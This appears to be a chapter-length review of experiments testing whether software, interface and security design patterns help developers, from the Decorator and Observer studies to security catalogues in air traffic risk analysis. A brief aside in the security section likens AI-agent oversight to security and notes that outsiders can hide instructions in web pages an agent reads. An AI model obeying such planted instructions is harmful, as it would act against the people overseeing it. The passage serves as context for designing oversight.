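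The failed replication was run in Madrid, where Juristo and Vegas reported in *Design Patterns in Software Maintenance* that their results were inconsistent with the original. Of their eight students, one lost an internet connection and all their data, and another gave up for lack of pattern knowledge, which left one of the four groups empty. The system recorded three of the remaining six as finishing the first graphics task in under ten seconds, while the others took 20 minutes or more. Juristo and Vegas acknowledge these problems, and their results are not evidence for or against patterns.

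In *A Multi-Site Joint Replication of a Design Patterns Experiment Using Moderator Variables*, Krein, Prechelt and colleagues got a clearer picture by combining the joint replication with the earlier experiments, for a total of 126 participants from five universities and 12 companies. Wilson (2016) includes their abstract in a review. Decorator was better than the simpler solution for developers who had at least some knowledge of it. Abstract Factory was about equal to the simpler solution, and developers needed more knowledge or experience to benefit from it. Differences in experience and pattern knowledge explained much of the disagreement between sites, although the researchers looked for these explanations after they had seen the data. Wilson thinks the findings about the two patterns matter less than showing that claims about software design can be tested rigorously.

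### What the reviews and surveys found

Zhang and Budgen (2012), in *What Do We Know about the Effectiveness of Software Design Patterns?*, looked for every empirical study of software patterns up to the end of 2009. They found 611 papers on patterns, of which 219 reported empirical work, about half of them self-described case studies. Only 20 met the reviewers' standards, 13 with experiments and seven with reports of experience. Two of the 13 repeated data from the others, leaving 11 papers with experiments from 15 years of interest in patterns.

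These experiments covered a narrow part of the subject. Only Composite, Observer and Visitor appeared in more than half of them, and eight of the 23 patterns appeared in none. (Composite lets a program treat a group of objects as if it were a single object.) In every experiment on object-oriented patterns, people studied or changed an existing program rather than developing a new one, although the Gang of Four's book is about design.

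To fill the gaps, Zhang and Budgen surveyed the researchers whose papers they had found, along with other people interested in patterns, and received 206 usable responses. According to Zhang, 175 respondents considered patterns useful and 155 reported on patterns they considered not useful. The two groups overlap heavily because the survey asked everyone about both. Observer and Composite ranked highest. Memento, which stores an object's earlier state so the program can restore it, received no favourable votes.

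People who write papers about patterns are likely to be in favour of them. Budgen acknowledges this in InfoQ's *Design Patterns*, a reprint of a magazine article, and argues that it makes their complaints more credible. Their praise is less credible for the same reason, and the survey collected opinions, not measurements. An earlier survey had shown how far opinions could differ. Foutse Khomh and Yann-Gaël Guéhéneuc asked 20 experienced developers to rate how all the Gang of Four patterns affect ten qualities of software, and the answers suggested that patterns often make several of those qualities worse.

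Zhang and Budgen's survey respondents disagreed about the Visitor, Singleton and Facade patterns. A follow-up survey by Zhang, Budgen and Drummond got 46 replies, nearly 85% of them from people with at least six years' experience of patterns. Some respondents valued Visitor for particular jobs, but others worried that it would limit what they could do later. Facade, which provides a simple interface to a complicated set of classes, raised similar but milder worries.

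### Overuse

Singleton is the best example of how people can misuse a pattern. It ensures that a program has only one object of its kind, which makes sense for something like a shared log file. But it also makes that object available everywhere, and programmers began to use it as a respectable way to create global variables, which are data that any part of the program can change. Global variables make faults hard to trace, and programming teachers had warned against them for decades. One respondent in Zhang's survey had last come across a Singleton five years earlier and found it "extremely painful" to add tests to the project.

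In an interview 15 years after the book came out, Erich Gamma, one of the Gang of Four, said he favoured dropping Singleton. He called its use a "design smell", a sign of a flaw in the design. The pattern's name probably made matters worse, because programmers who would object to a global variable may think a Singleton follows the book.

Factory patterns have a similar problem. They replace the ordinary way of creating an object with a request to another object, which allows the program to decide later what kind to create. Ellis and colleagues (2007), whose experiment Zhang includes, gave 12 programmers tasks that involved creating objects either through a factory or directly. The programmers found factories harder to use whatever the context. Ellis and colleagues add that other designs can achieve many of the same benefits without this difficulty, so a library author who adds a factory just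 in case makes the library harder for everybody to use.

Prechelt and colleagues concluded from their results that universities should teach the alternatives along with the patterns. A student who knows only the Observer pattern can't judge when a program is too simple to need it.

### Which claims hold up

Two summaries of this research seem to contradict each other. A chapter in *Making Software*, a 2010 collection on evidence in software engineering, finds "strong empirical evidence" that patterns improve quality and productivity in maintenance, and adds that "the trust in design patterns was not misplaced!" *Design patterns* (Budgen, 2013) finds "only limited empirical evidence" that the Gang of Four patterns transfer design knowledge usefully or lead to better designs. Considering each claim separately resolves part of the disagreement.

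The claim that patterns give developers a shared vocabulary has the best support. Labels helped in several of the 1997 comparisons. In another experiment, summarised by Zhang, Barbara Unger and Walter Tichy recorded pairs of graduate students working on maintenance tasks and found that they communicated better when both knew the patterns. Industry reports also support the claim. Riehle (2010), in *Lessons Learned from Using Design Patterns in Industry Projects*, describes patterns as an important part of experienced developers' vocabulary and recommends that companies develop their own design language. These benefits depend on people already knowing the patterns.

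Both summaries go too far on maintenance. The *Making Software* chapter rests on a few experiments, all of which Tichy helped to run, and it came out before the joint replication. Its evidence is strong for Decorator but not for patterns in general. Budgen's claim that the maintenance experiments provided "little, if any, support for the benefits of using patterns" is hard to reconcile with the Decorator results. When the Munich engineers added error correction, 13 of the 15 working without the pattern made errors, and none of those working with it did. However, 6 of the 14 working with the pattern made errors when creating a channel. Decorator's advantage in extending the program reappeared in Norway, and the pooled analysis also favours it. The two main experiments on Observer conflict, though the more realistic one was favourable and experienced users like the pattern. Abstract Factory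 makes little difference, and Visitor is a poor choice for a team that doesn't know it well.

In a larger study, *Do Maintainers Utilize Deployed Design Patterns Effectively?* (2007), Ng and colleagues had 215 undergraduates modify programs that already contained patterns. Those who used the patterns delivered code with fewer faults, but this result is less favourable to patterns than it looks, because the students decided for themselves whether to use them. The better programmers may have been more likely both to recognise a pattern and to avoid mistakes.

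Little evidence supports the claim that patterns make novices better designers. The *Making Software* chapter mentions some evidence that weaker designers catch up with stronger ones when they use patterns, but it comes from people working on existing programs. Zhang reports two studies of students who had to apply patterns to a design. In one, they struggled to fit patterns into their first diagrams, and in the other, they found it hard to connect patterns with specific problems. Unlike someone changing existing code, who can copy a pattern already there, a designer has to decide whether the pattern belongs. That decision depends on context and forces, the parts of a pattern that take experience to judge. Budgen concludes that using patterns effectively "requires much more than a catalog".

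Researchers have barely tested whether patterns lead to better new programs. The main argument for patterns is that flexibility helps over years of unforeseen changes, but the experiments lasted a few hours and the researchers chose the changes. In 2001 Prechelt and colleagues listed the long-term effects of patterns, over many interacting changes, as a question for future research. Zhang and Budgen, whose search covered the next eight years, found no experiment on it.

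## Do patterns help people design interfaces?

Researchers in interface design gave people a set of patterns and a blank sheet of paper, then asked judges to rate the designs, a test that software researchers had mostly not run. In three such experiments between 2004 and 2008, the judges found almost no difference in overall quality between designs made with patterns and those made without them.

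### Two reasons to want interface patterns

An interface pattern describes what a user sees and does, not how the code works. Jenifer Tidwell's "Go Back to a Safe Place", an example Dearden and Finlay use, recommends giving people an obvious way to return to a state they know, such as a website's home page. Jan Borchers wrote "Easy Handover" for museum exhibits, where one visitor often takes over from another halfway through. It recommends letting the newcomer restart easily and change settings such as the language at any point.

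Many designers wanted patterns for professional use. A workshop at a 1999 conference defined the goal of an interface pattern language as sharing successful solutions among professionals. Erickson (2000) wanted each project to have a language that everyone could use, which was closer to Alexander's aim. He argued in *Lingua Francas for Design* that design is mostly communication, and that the people involved increasingly lack a common language. Engineers, artists and social scientists each bring their own concepts. Users are worst off, because the designers' concepts come from a profession, not from the users' daily lives.

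His model was Manteo, a small town in North Carolina that lost its trade when a new road bypassed it. In 1980 the town hired the designer Randolph Hester to revive the waterfront for tourists without spoiling what residents liked. Surveys produced only vague answers about friendliness, so Hester's team spent several weeks mapping what people did and where. Residents then ranked the places on the team's list. Their favourites included some unreadable street signs and a gravel car park where people watched the sunset. Several places ranked above the churches. One resident called the list the town's "Sacred Structure". Seven years later, people in Manteo still used it to argue about new buildings.

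Manteo is a good example of how a common language can help, but Hester did not use a pattern language there. He built the vocabulary from scratch, which took time and skill that few software projects can spare. Erickson hoped that existing patterns would give other projects a head start, but told a sceptical reviewer that this was "a hope and not a fact".

He also sketched how it might work in an office. At one design consultancy, staff were often away from their desks, and the receptionist knew where to find them, partly because she booked the meeting rooms. An automatic booking system would save her some work, but she might lose track of people. Once the firm has a pattern called Receptionist as Hub, anyone can raise this objection before the firm buys the system.

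### Trials with users

Dearden, Finlay and two colleagues came closest to testing whether patterns help users take part in design. Wania (2008) summarises their trials in *Examining the Impact of an Information Retrieval Pattern Language on the Design*. In one, six people drew paper prototypes of a travel website using patterns for airline and rail sites. Some had an hour to read the patterns first, and others received them at the start or as they went along. The team concluded that patterns may empower users, but made no claim about the quality of the prototypes.

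In another trial, six people, five of whom had web design experience, planned a site for teaching presentation skills while a facilitator suggested patterns. They enjoyed the exercise but said they could not have finished without the facilitator. They found the patterns too detailed, and the examples and the solutions in bold type most useful. In a third trial, four people with varying musical experience all produced blues music using 11 patterns, though the team could not judge how good it was.

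None of these trials included a group with a facilitator and no patterns, so the facilitator may have produced most of the benefit. The preference for examples and bold type is also a concern, because a reader who looks only at those misses the context and forces.

### What the field disagreed about

Dearden and Finlay list 13 characteristics that authors considered essential to a pattern, though different authors chose different ones. Those writing about software cared about marking the parts of a program that must stay open to change, a concern that those writing about interfaces hardly mentioned. Some authors saw patterns mainly as records of successful practice, and others saw them as a convenient format for advice.

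They also disagreed about what the patterns were supposed to achieve. Their proposed equivalents of Alexander's "quality without a name" included transparency, engagement and plain usability. This matters because a pattern can only be as good as its author's idea of success. For example, a dishonest shop could follow every web pattern in the group "Building Trust and Credibility", which Dearden and Finlay criticise for concentrating on a site's appearance and its statements about itself while ignoring how the organisation behaves.

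Authors kept writing the same patterns under different names. Tidwell's Step-by-Step Instructions, Martijn van Welie's Wizard and Douglas van Duyne's Process Funnel all describe leading a user through a task one stage at a time. Dearden and Finlay blame the incentives, which gave few people a reason to test or repair an old pattern. Some workshops admitted only people who brought a new pattern or language, academics needed publications, and copyright discouraged revision, as it had with Alexander's book. By 2007, there were more than 400 published interface patterns, according to a count that Wania cites.

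### Patterns written before practice had settled

The first controlled experiment with designers used patterns for ubiquitous computing, at a time when the technology hardly existed. Chung, Hong and colleagues (2004), in *Development and Evaluation of Emerging Design Patterns for Ubiquitous Computing*, wrote 45 patterns for these systems, which spread sensors, small devices and wireless networks through everyday life. They called the patterns "pre-patterns" because neither designers nor users had widely adopted the solutions.

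Pattern authors usually wait until solutions have worked in practice, but Chung's team wrote early to reach designers before bad habits became standards. That had already happened with blue web links, although blue is a poor colour for the human eye. Microsoft later wrote patterns for AI interfaces, another young field. Without years of use to look back on, however, authors have to guess which solutions will last. Chung's team started with about 80 ideas from the research literature, looked for at least two examples of each, and dropped the weaker ones. Four other researchers then guessed each pattern's content from its name and commented on the text.

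Sixteen pairs of designers took part in two rounds. In the first, nine pairs, four of which had the patterns, spent 80 minutes designing a location-based service for shoppers in a mall. Three judges, who did not know which pairs had used patterns, watched each pair present its design and found no statistically significant difference in creativity, completeness or quality.

For the second round, the team simplified the patterns and cut them to 30. Six new pairs used the patterns after 15 minutes of reading and a short quiz. One new pair worked without them, and the team added the five pairs without patterns from the first round to make the groups equal. New judges rated how far they agreed with ten statements about each design. The table gives average scores out of seven for all three first-round measures and for the four second-round statements for which Chung and colleagues published figures.

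| Judges' rating | Less experienced, with patterns | Less experienced, without | Experienced, with patterns | Experienced, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one: creativity | 5.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Round one: completeness | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Round one: quality | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Round two: useful at the mall | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Round two: speeds up tasks | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
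| Round two: makes information more available | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Round two: does not compromise privacy | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

A few differences in the second round were statistically significant, most of them between experienced and inexperienced pairs. But the team used a loose threshold, which one comparison in ten would pass by chance. Their table suggests that they made four comparisons for each of the ten statements, or 40 in all, so about four would be expected to pass even if there were no real differences.

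Chung and colleagues still conclude from the videotapes that patterns helped novices. Two inexperienced pairs without patterns struggled to understand what the devices could do. One of them spent a long time working out how a map of the user's surroundings should behave, which they could have learned from a pattern called Active Map. Two inexperienced pairs with patterns had no such trouble. But one of those pairs had designed location-based services before, and the researchers, unlike the judges, knew which pairs had the patterns.

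In the second round, the judges gave novices with patterns lower scores than novices without them on seven of the ten statements. Experienced pairs with patterns scored at least as well as those without on nine. The team suggests that experts know better how to apply patterns. That fits the software experiments, in which people often needed to know a pattern before it helped them. But the groups here were so small that one talented pair could have changed the result.

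In the second round, 9 of the 12 designers said the patterns had helped with the task, and 11 expected them to help with future work. One compared them to a checklist. These opinions are a poor guide to design quality, since the novices scored no better with the patterns.

### The privacy patterns that nobody used

Fifteen of the 45 patterns, such as Limited Data Retention and Invisible Mode, dealt with privacy. Nearly every pair in the first round realised that a service tracking shoppers raised a privacy problem. They struggled with it for a while, then put it aside to work on the main features. No pair used the privacy patterns in any meaningful way. After the revision, four of the six pairs with patterns discussed privacy, but only one used any of the patterns to address it.

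Chung and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the larger patterns, which designers read first, said too little about privacy. Second, the privacy patterns were abstract and hard to illustrate, and designers mostly leafed through the set looking at pictures. Third, privacy only becomes concrete in a particular task, so general advice about it rarely gives designers a solution they can copy. The team adds that customers seldom choose a product for its privacy, so designers naturally deal with the main functions first.

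Patterns may not suit requirements such as privacy, which concern how a whole system behaves rather than any one of its functions. Iachello and Abowd (2005) mention this broader possibility in *An Evaluation Of The Comprehensibility and Usability Of a Design Method* and attribute it to Chung's team. Iachello and Abowd instead proposed a procedure in which designers weigh an application's usefulness against its harm to people's privacy and record their reasons for each choice.

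Three pairs of master's students had the option of using the procedure. Two pairs designed a phone service for finding friends. The pair that used the procedure listed three explicit threats to privacy or security, while the pair that declined listed none. The third pair used it for a system that recorded children in a classroom, and listed 13. This evidence is encouraging but very weak, because the students chose whether to use the procedure. They were also information security students whose assignment was to design for privacy and security, whereas Chung's designers had been asked to design a shopping service.

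That difference in the assignment is probably the most useful clue. The designers in the mall experiment had noticed the privacy problem and had the relevant advice available, but their task gave them little reason to use it. Oversight of an AI agent is in a similar position, because the people who install an agent mainly want it to get work done. Security is also usually secondary to the main task, and researchers later tested security patterns in separate experiments.

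### Larger experiments and a comparison with guidelines

Two members of Chung's team helped run a similar but larger study, *The impact of pre-patterns on the design of digital home applications* (Saponas, Prabaker and colleagues, 2006). In it, 44 designers worked in pairs for two hours to brainstorm and design a system for keeping track of food at home. Half of the pairs could consult 48 pre-patterns on a website.

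According to Wania's summary, three outside experts found 220 distinct problems in the designs made without patterns and 183 in those made with them. Saponas and colleagues took this as a sign that patterns remove mistakes early. But the gap was smaller for severe problems, and the experts' scores for completeness and overall quality did not differ significantly. The experts also scored the designs made without patterns as more detailed, which might explain some of the extra problems, because a detailed design gives a critic more to object to.

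Neither experiment compared patterns with other advice. Cowley and Wesson made that comparison in *An Experiment to Measure the Usefulness of Patterns in the Interaction Design* (2005). They had 33 postgraduate students evaluate and redesign a ceramics shop's website, then design a new online shop. One group used patterns and the other used guidelines on the same topics. Dearden and Finlay's 2006 review complained that nobody had tried such a comparison, so it was slightly out of date on this point when it appeared.

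The students rated the two kinds of advice about equally. For effectiveness in designing the new site, patterns averaged 3.8 out of five and guidelines 3.7. Guidelines did better for finding faults in the existing site, at 4.0 against 3.5. They also scored higher for how well they were organised, although links between entries are supposed to be an advantage of patterns. Cowley and Wesson reasonably conclude that designers find patterns useful, but their figures give no reason to prefer patterns to guidelines. They left the comparison of the actual designs to future work.

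Wania studied 30 search systems and wrote 39 linked patterns for searching, such as highlighting the user's search terms in the results. She then asked 52 students to sketch a search system. One group had the patterns, another had ten well-known guidelines and a third had neither. Two professors rated the sketches for ease of use, detail, completeness and overall quality, and found no significant differences between the groups on any of the four. The time spent sketching didn't differ significantly either, averaging 21 minutes with patterns, 23 with guidelines and 20 with neither. Before sketching, the patterns group spent nearly 18 minutes reading and sorting the patterns, while the guidelines group spent four minutes reading the guidelines.

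With about 17 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between any two groups only if it was large, a little over one point on the seven-point scale. Patterns may have had a smaller effect that the experiment missed. But the guidelines filled two pages and the patterns about 60, so even a small benefit would have required much more reading.

Wania then counted how many of her patterns appeared in the sketches. Students who had read the patterns used 17 on average, while those with no advice used between 13 and 14. The students with no advice may have known many of the patterns from using search engines, since Google's contained 28 of the 39. Sketches with more of the patterns also received higher ratings. This doesn't show that the patterns caused the higher ratings, because students who took more trouble would probably have included more features and drawn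 them better. Students who spent longer on their sketches did get higher ratings.

### Were researchers looking for the wrong benefit?

*Pattern languages in the wild* (Wania and Atwood, 2009) accepts that controlled studies show "practically no benefit" from using pattern languages in design. It argues that researchers had been looking in the wrong places and for the wrong benefits, and reports evidence of benefits found by moving from the laboratory to a real setting. Wania's earlier thesis had suggested possible benefits, including communication, understanding other people's designs and preserving an organisation's knowledge, but acknowledged that these had no empirical support yet.

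The argument is somewhat persuasive. The experiments collected first sketches, made in a couple of hours at most, and nobody had to build the result or explain it to a new colleague a year later. Also, the best-supported claim about patterns in software is that they provide a shared vocabulary. But the argument's supporters need to say what would count against it. Otherwise they could answer every disappointing experiment by naming another benefit, much as Alexander could dismiss any successful building that broke his patterns.

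Wania and Atwood conclude that pattern languages are real. If this means that designers reuse familiar solutions, the students who drew search boxes without any advice are good evidence for it. But their drawings don't show that anyone should write the solutions down, and they suggest that designers in a familiar field can do without a catalogue of them.

Wania also suggests that patterns might help people who are new to a field. Many of the designers in Chung's and Saponas's experiments were working in fields they didn't know, and patterns did not reliably improve their designs either. That counts against the suggestion, though both experiments were small. Her other suggestion, that patterns might improve the third or fourth version of a design, has not been tested.

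Researchers could test the claim about communication fairly easily. In each trial, one team would design a system and hand it to a second team, with some of the system's future users present, as Erickson would have wanted. Some pairs of teams would share a set of patterns, and others would get the same advice in the form of illustrated guidelines. The researchers would ask the second team and the users why each feature was there, and compare their answers with the first team's reasons. If the people with patterns understood no more than the others, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

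The evidence so far is mixed. In Chung's first round, designers rarely said the patterns' names and mostly pointed at the pictures, which they could also have done with a picture book. They used the names more in the second round, and one pair saved time by writing pattern numbers on their sketches. Cowley and Wesson's students rated patterns 3.1 out of five as a shared language, the same as guidelines.

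In laboratory experiments, advice can help when it deals with things people forget. Wania describes an experiment by Golden, John and Bass, who asked 18 graduate students to change a software design so that users could cancel a command. One group received only a paragraph describing the situation. A second group also received a list of what the software has to take care of when someone cancels, and a third received the paragraph, the list and a sample solution. The students with all three parts covered about three times as many of the listed items as those with only the paragraph, in the same amount of time.

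People who had the list covered more items, as expected, but experts who rated the designs for quality also preferred those made with the full set. Adding the sample solution to the list brought no statistically significant improvement. Wania doesn't count this as a test of interface patterns, because the material differed in content and purpose. It is still the most promising result of the group for anyone writing advice on safety, and most of the benefit seems to have come from a checklist.

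## Do patterns pass security knowledge to people who lack it?

Yoder and Barcalow introduced security patterns in 1997. Each pattern describes a recurring threat and a known defence, and later authors promised that designers with no security training could use them. In the best-known test of that promise, novices with patterns did no better than novices without them. Some narrower kinds of advice have done well, though mostly in less demanding experiments.

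Security is the closest precedent for overseeing AI agents, partly because its failures are hard to see. A login page with a serious flaw looks the same to users as a sound one. Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners from 15 companies for *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*. Two of them said they often learn that a security feature needs work only after someone has discovered or exploited a weakness. An adversary may also look for the one case the designer forgot, so years of trouble-free use are little evidence that a system is secure.

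Most people who design the defences are not security specialists either. All but three of the people Hermann and colleagues interviewed said that ordinary developers build security features as part of their normal work. Customers seldom push for more security. One developer described the priorities as "functionality, performance, security", in that order.

Someone who sets up oversight for an AI agent is in much the same position. Serious mistakes are rare among thousands of harmless actions, an outsider can hide instructions in a web page the agent reads, and the person writing the approval rules may know a lot about the business but very little about safety.

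### A security pattern and its gaps

*A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (Mattukat and Lichter, 2026) describes 14 ways for a system to check who a user is. The catalogue is for software architects and engineers who are not security experts. One entry, Passkey Authentication, applies when a system has many remote users, physical tokens such as smart cards would take too much effort to hand out, and passwords are too easy to steal. Thieves often get passwords by phishing, or tricking people into typing them into a fake site.

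The solution replaces the password with a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The user's phone or computer creates both keys, sends the public one to the system and keeps the private one. When the user logs in, the system sends a challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the system checks the signature with the public key. The user never types a secret that a fake site could capture. The device should ask for a fingerprint or a PIN before it signs anything, so the entry also links to other patterns.

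The forces are mostly about dependence on the device. A user who loses it may be locked out. Copying the keys to other devices through Apple or Google solves that problem but makes the user depend on the company's services, which may conflict with an employer's rules. Older devices may not support passkeys.

This entry is much better than most, but it contradicts itself on an important point. Its listed benefits include "eliminating the need for credential recovery mechanisms", while its forces include the risk that someone who loses a device can't log in without a separate recovery method. A specialist will notice this and design the recovery method carefully, because an attacker who can't break the passkey will target recovery instead. A novice who reads only the benefits may not plan for recovery until a customer is locked out.

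Older security patterns leave out more. In *Security Patterns 2.0*, Van den Berghe, Yskout and Joosen (2018) examine the well-known Authenticator pattern, which amounts to advice to verify a user's identity and then issue some proof of it. The pattern gives little help with how to store the information used to verify identity, how to tie the proof to the user, or when to check it again. They add that all security patterns fail to describe the attacker explicitly. This is a serious omission from a pattern's context, because designers have to work out for themselves that authentication does little to stop a dishonest employee, who can already log in.

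Van den Berghe and colleagues cite a survey of Chinese practitioners in which just over 20% had ever used a security pattern. Developers often reuse security solutions, but they tend to get them from sources other than patterns. In 20 of Hermann's 26 interviews, practitioners said they relied on the secure defaults of popular frameworks and cloud services. One manager admitted not knowing what goes on inside them and trusted that they follow good practice, or "at least that's what I hope". Security knowledge reaches these people in finished components, without the reasoning behind it.

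### The banking experiment

Yskout and colleagues (2015), in *Do security patterns really help designers?*, asked 32 teams of master's students to design a banking system of realistic size, some with security patterns and some without. The students were taking a software architecture course and represented designers with little security expertise, the people security patterns are supposed to help. Yskout and colleagues detected no difference between the two groups in the security of their designs or in their productivity. The teams still preferred to work with patterns.

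How much this rules out depends on how large a difference the experiment could have detected. With n teams in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. If the groups were equal in size, each had 16 teams, and the detectable difference was about one standard deviation. A difference that large would put the average team with patterns ahead of about 84% of the teams without them.

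An effect half that size would still be valuable, but an experiment with 32 teams would fail to detect it about 70% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 126 teams. The banking experiment therefore makes it unlikely that patterns bring novices close to the level of specialists, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

Choosing the right pattern may be an obstacle. In an earlier experiment, *Does organizing security patterns focus architectural choices?* (2012), Yskout's group asked 90 master's students to make a software design more secure by adding patterns to it. The group was testing whether extra notes in the patterns' documentation, which other authors had proposed, would make the patterns easier to use. Students with the notes considered fewer alternatives before choosing a pattern, but they took just as long to choose. Perhaps they spent most of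 the time judging whether a promising pattern fit the system, and a few notes can't replace that judgement.

### Experiments in which patterns helped

*Evaluation of the Pattern-based method for Secure Development (PbSD)* (2012) covers one task, deciding who may see or change which parts of a database. The method guides designers through an organisation's access rules, checks that the design follows them, then generates the database's structure. In a controlled experiment, the researchers compared it with writing the rules directly in SQL, the usual database language, using a security feature in Oracle's software. People who used the pattern-based method produced better access rules for whole tables, columns and individual rows. They also finished sooner and found the method clearer.

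This is a good result for the method, but not necessarily for patterns. The automatic checking may have prevented many of the mistakes, and nobody in the experiment used the same tool without patterns. The researchers write that the results "may" indicate similar benefits from patterns in general, and that this needs further study.

People who commission software often describe what it should do without mentioning security. In *Identifying the Implied*, Riaz, King and colleagues built and tested a different kind of help, a tool that suggests templates for the missing security requirements. The tool reads the description one sentence at a time and uses machine learning to identify the security goals each sentence implies. In one of their examples, a requirement that a hospital system let staff view a patient's discharge instructions implies that the system must keep the instructions confidential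 and record who looked at them. The user then fills in the details of the suggested templates.

Fifty graduate students in North Carolina took part in the first test of the tool. The experiment was then repeated there, in Italy and in Costa Rica, for a total of 205 participants. On average, participants with the suggested templates identified 84% more of the requirements on a reference list than participants without them. Their advantage in coverage and efficiency was statistically significant in two of the three replications. Few findings about patterns have held up in this many repeated experiments. Individual participants with templates still missed a number of requirements. The control group had no written advice, so a plain checklist might have worked as well as the templates.

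*Mitigating Security Threats Using Tactics and Patterns* (Pedraza-García, Noël and colleagues, 2016) reports a third success. Forty undergraduates analysed and modified a simple tsunami warning system. The study compared two methods, one based on patterns and the other on "tactics", which are more general design strategies. The students dealt with threats better when they used patterns, averaging 3.0 out of five against 1.9 with tactics. Earlier experiments with professionals had favoured tactics, and Pedraza-García and colleagues suspect that novices benefit more from detailed advice than from high-level concepts. That is plausible, though the two methods also differed in how they led the students through the analysis.

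These results don't justify Riaz and colleagues' summary of the field. They write that, with the "notable exception" of Zhang and Budgen, every experiment showed patterns, catalogues and similar aids improving novices' performance. But they had just cited work by Yskout's group, whose banking experiment did not show that improvement.

### Finding and checking

Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023), in *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis*, asked who benefits from a catalogue and how. They started from a 2001 theory by the information systems researcher Lynne Markus, who argued that written knowledge is useful only if readers can supply some of the unwritten knowledge behind it, and that different readers need different help. People who return to knowledge they recorded themselves mostly lack details about their own context. Novices have trouble finding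 the right entry, picking out what is relevant, and applying it to their own case.

Labunets and colleagues interviewed 20 experts in air traffic management, who had an average of seven years' experience in assessing risks. The more senior ones said they would think about a system first and then open the catalogue of threats and defences. One recommended using it "after the brainstorming" to check that the analysis included all the defences. The researchers theorised from this that novices use a catalogue to find threats and defences, whereas experts use it to check that they haven't missed any. They expected experts to do better with a catalogue than without one, and novices to do better with a short catalogue specific to their field, because a long one would overwhelm them.

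The experiments used a planned system that would let air traffic controllers run an airport remotely, using cameras and other sensors. Participants had to identify threats to the system and propose defences against them, called security controls. The air traffic catalogue had 155 pages and covered 32 threats, each linked to suitable controls. The general catalogue, published by the German government, had about 2,500 pages, with 621 threats and 1,444 controls. Independent specialists rated the results from one (bad) to five (excellent).

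| Participants | Catalogue | Number | Threats | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Air traffic | 5 pairs | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Students | General | 4 pairs | 3.08 | 3.58 |
| Professionals with security knowledge | Either | 4 people | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Professionals with security knowledge | None | 5 people | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Professionals without security knowledge | Either | 6 people | 2.50 | 2.50 |

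The raters expected more of professionals, so the students' scores can't be compared with the others.

The prediction about experts had the most support. Professionals with security knowledge who used a catalogue scored more than a point higher on threats, and nearly a point higher on controls, than those without one. Both differences were statistically significant, but they come from nine people, and one or two unusually good analysts among the four with catalogues could account for much of the gap. The scores also don't show how those four used their catalogues, so the best evidence that experts use them for checking is still what experts said about themselves.

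The prediction about novices mostly failed. Students with the short catalogue did slightly better on threats and slightly worse on controls, but neither difference was significant. Labunets and colleagues also tested whether the two groups were equivalent, with true averages less than 0.7 points apart, and the results fell just short of the usual standard. Nine pairs were too few to establish either a difference or equivalence.

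For their third and most practical hypothesis, Labunets and colleagues tested whether air traffic professionals with a catalogue but no security knowledge could match security experts without a catalogue. The professionals scored a little lower, and the result was inconclusive. The paper's conclusion still recommends such a catalogue as "your second-best bet" where security expertise is expensive. The experiment can't support this recommendation because every participant without security knowledge had a catalogue, so it doesn't show how the six professionals or the 18 students would have done without one.

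Among professionals with a catalogue, those who already knew about security scored 4.12 for threats and those who didn't scored 2.50. This comparison, which is in the table but which the researchers do not stress, is more discouraging. The groups are tiny, but Markus's theory would predict this gap if a catalogue mainly helps people who can supply the missing knowledge themselves.

The participants' comments support this. One person working without a catalogue saw others get "lost in the pages" of the general one and keep returning with the same two or three items. A user of the air traffic catalogue said they read only the titles, which were enough to produce an answer. Another called finding the controls "a mechanical task" once the threat was known. That saves time, but a designer who works mechanically won't notice when the standard control doesn't suit the system.

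### Does narrow advice work better?

Patterns helped most clearly when the advice concerned one task, and least clearly when novices had to secure or analyse a whole system. One hypothesis is that narrow patterns work where broad catalogues fail.

The air traffic experiment is the most direct test of the hypothesis, and the result is weak evidence against it. The students' narrow catalogue was about a sixteenth as long as the general one but did not clearly improve their work. However, it was narrow only in covering one industry. Students still had to decide which of its 32 threats mattered, whereas the database designers knew from the start that they had to control access.

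Who decides that a piece of advice applies may matter more. The database designers' assignment specified which advice applied, and software suggested templates to Riaz's participants for each sentence. Both spare novices the steps that Markus thought they would find hardest. The tsunami experiment fits this explanation less well, since the students still had to match defences to threats. However, a detailed pattern probably makes that easier than a general tactic does.

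If this is right, a tool that selects patterns could help more than a shorter catalogue. *SecuRe* (2025) describes a tool that recommends security patterns to software architects. Its developers have tried it in an initial case study and plan to evaluate it with experts. Such a tool also creates a new risk, because a novice can't easily tell when its recommendation is wrong. Riaz and colleagues cautiously report some signs that participants could tell relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones.

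The successes may have come from measuring easier things. Someone given a template for confidentiality will probably write more requirements about confidentiality. That is useful, since people do forget such things, and it agrees with the earlier experiment in which a list helped students design a cancel command. But a system can meet every requirement on a list and still be insecure because of how its parts fit together.

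Lists also leave gaps even when people work through them carefully. *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (Tuma, Hosseini and colleagues, 2019) contains a catalogue of 19 common flaws, each with yes-or-no questions, such as whether every user passes a login check before reaching valuable data. Three master's students and three doctoral students used it to inspect the design of a home monitoring system. Nearly 93% of the flaws they reported were real, but they found only about half of the 48 flaws in the design. The study had no control group, so they might have found far fewer without the catalogue. Still, a manager who receives such a report should assume that it probably omits about as many flaws as it lists.

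A narrow aid can also improve a solution's structure without improving its security. Cunha and Pombo (2023), in *Automated Reusable Tests for Mitigating Secure Pattern Interpretation Errors*, had 70 junior programmers implement three security patterns. In one task, the program had to show a user's full record to its owner and only the public parts to anyone else. Almost all the programs did this correctly, but many lacked the structure the pattern prescribes, and about a third of the programmers could not explain the pattern after using it. When the same programmers tried again with automatic tests for the structure, all the structural errors disappeared.

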